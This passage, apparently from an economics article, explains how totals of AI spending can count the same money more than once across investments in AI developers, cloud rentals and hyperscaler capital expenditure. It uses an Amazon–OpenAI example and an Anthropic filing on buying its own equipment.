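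A total for AI spending can count the same money a third time if it includes investments in AI developers. Amazon bought $15 billion of OpenAI's shares in the first quarter of 2026 and agreed to buy another $35 billion if certain conditions are met. OpenAI is also an AWS customer. If it spent Amazon's $15 billion on renting servers that AWS had bought for $15 billion, adding all three amounts would give $45 billion of "AI investment". Only the server purchase is capital spending, and Amazon records the share purchase separately from capex.

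Leaving out developers will become less accurate as they start to buy their own equipment. In the filing for its share sale, quoted by Klein, Anthropic says it buys some computing equipment directly, puts it in leased data centres and expects its capital expenditures to "increase significantly". No cloud provider's capex includes that equipment. If a developer spends $15 billion on renting computing and $5 billion on its own servers, an analyst should add only the $5 billion to the hyperscalers' capex.
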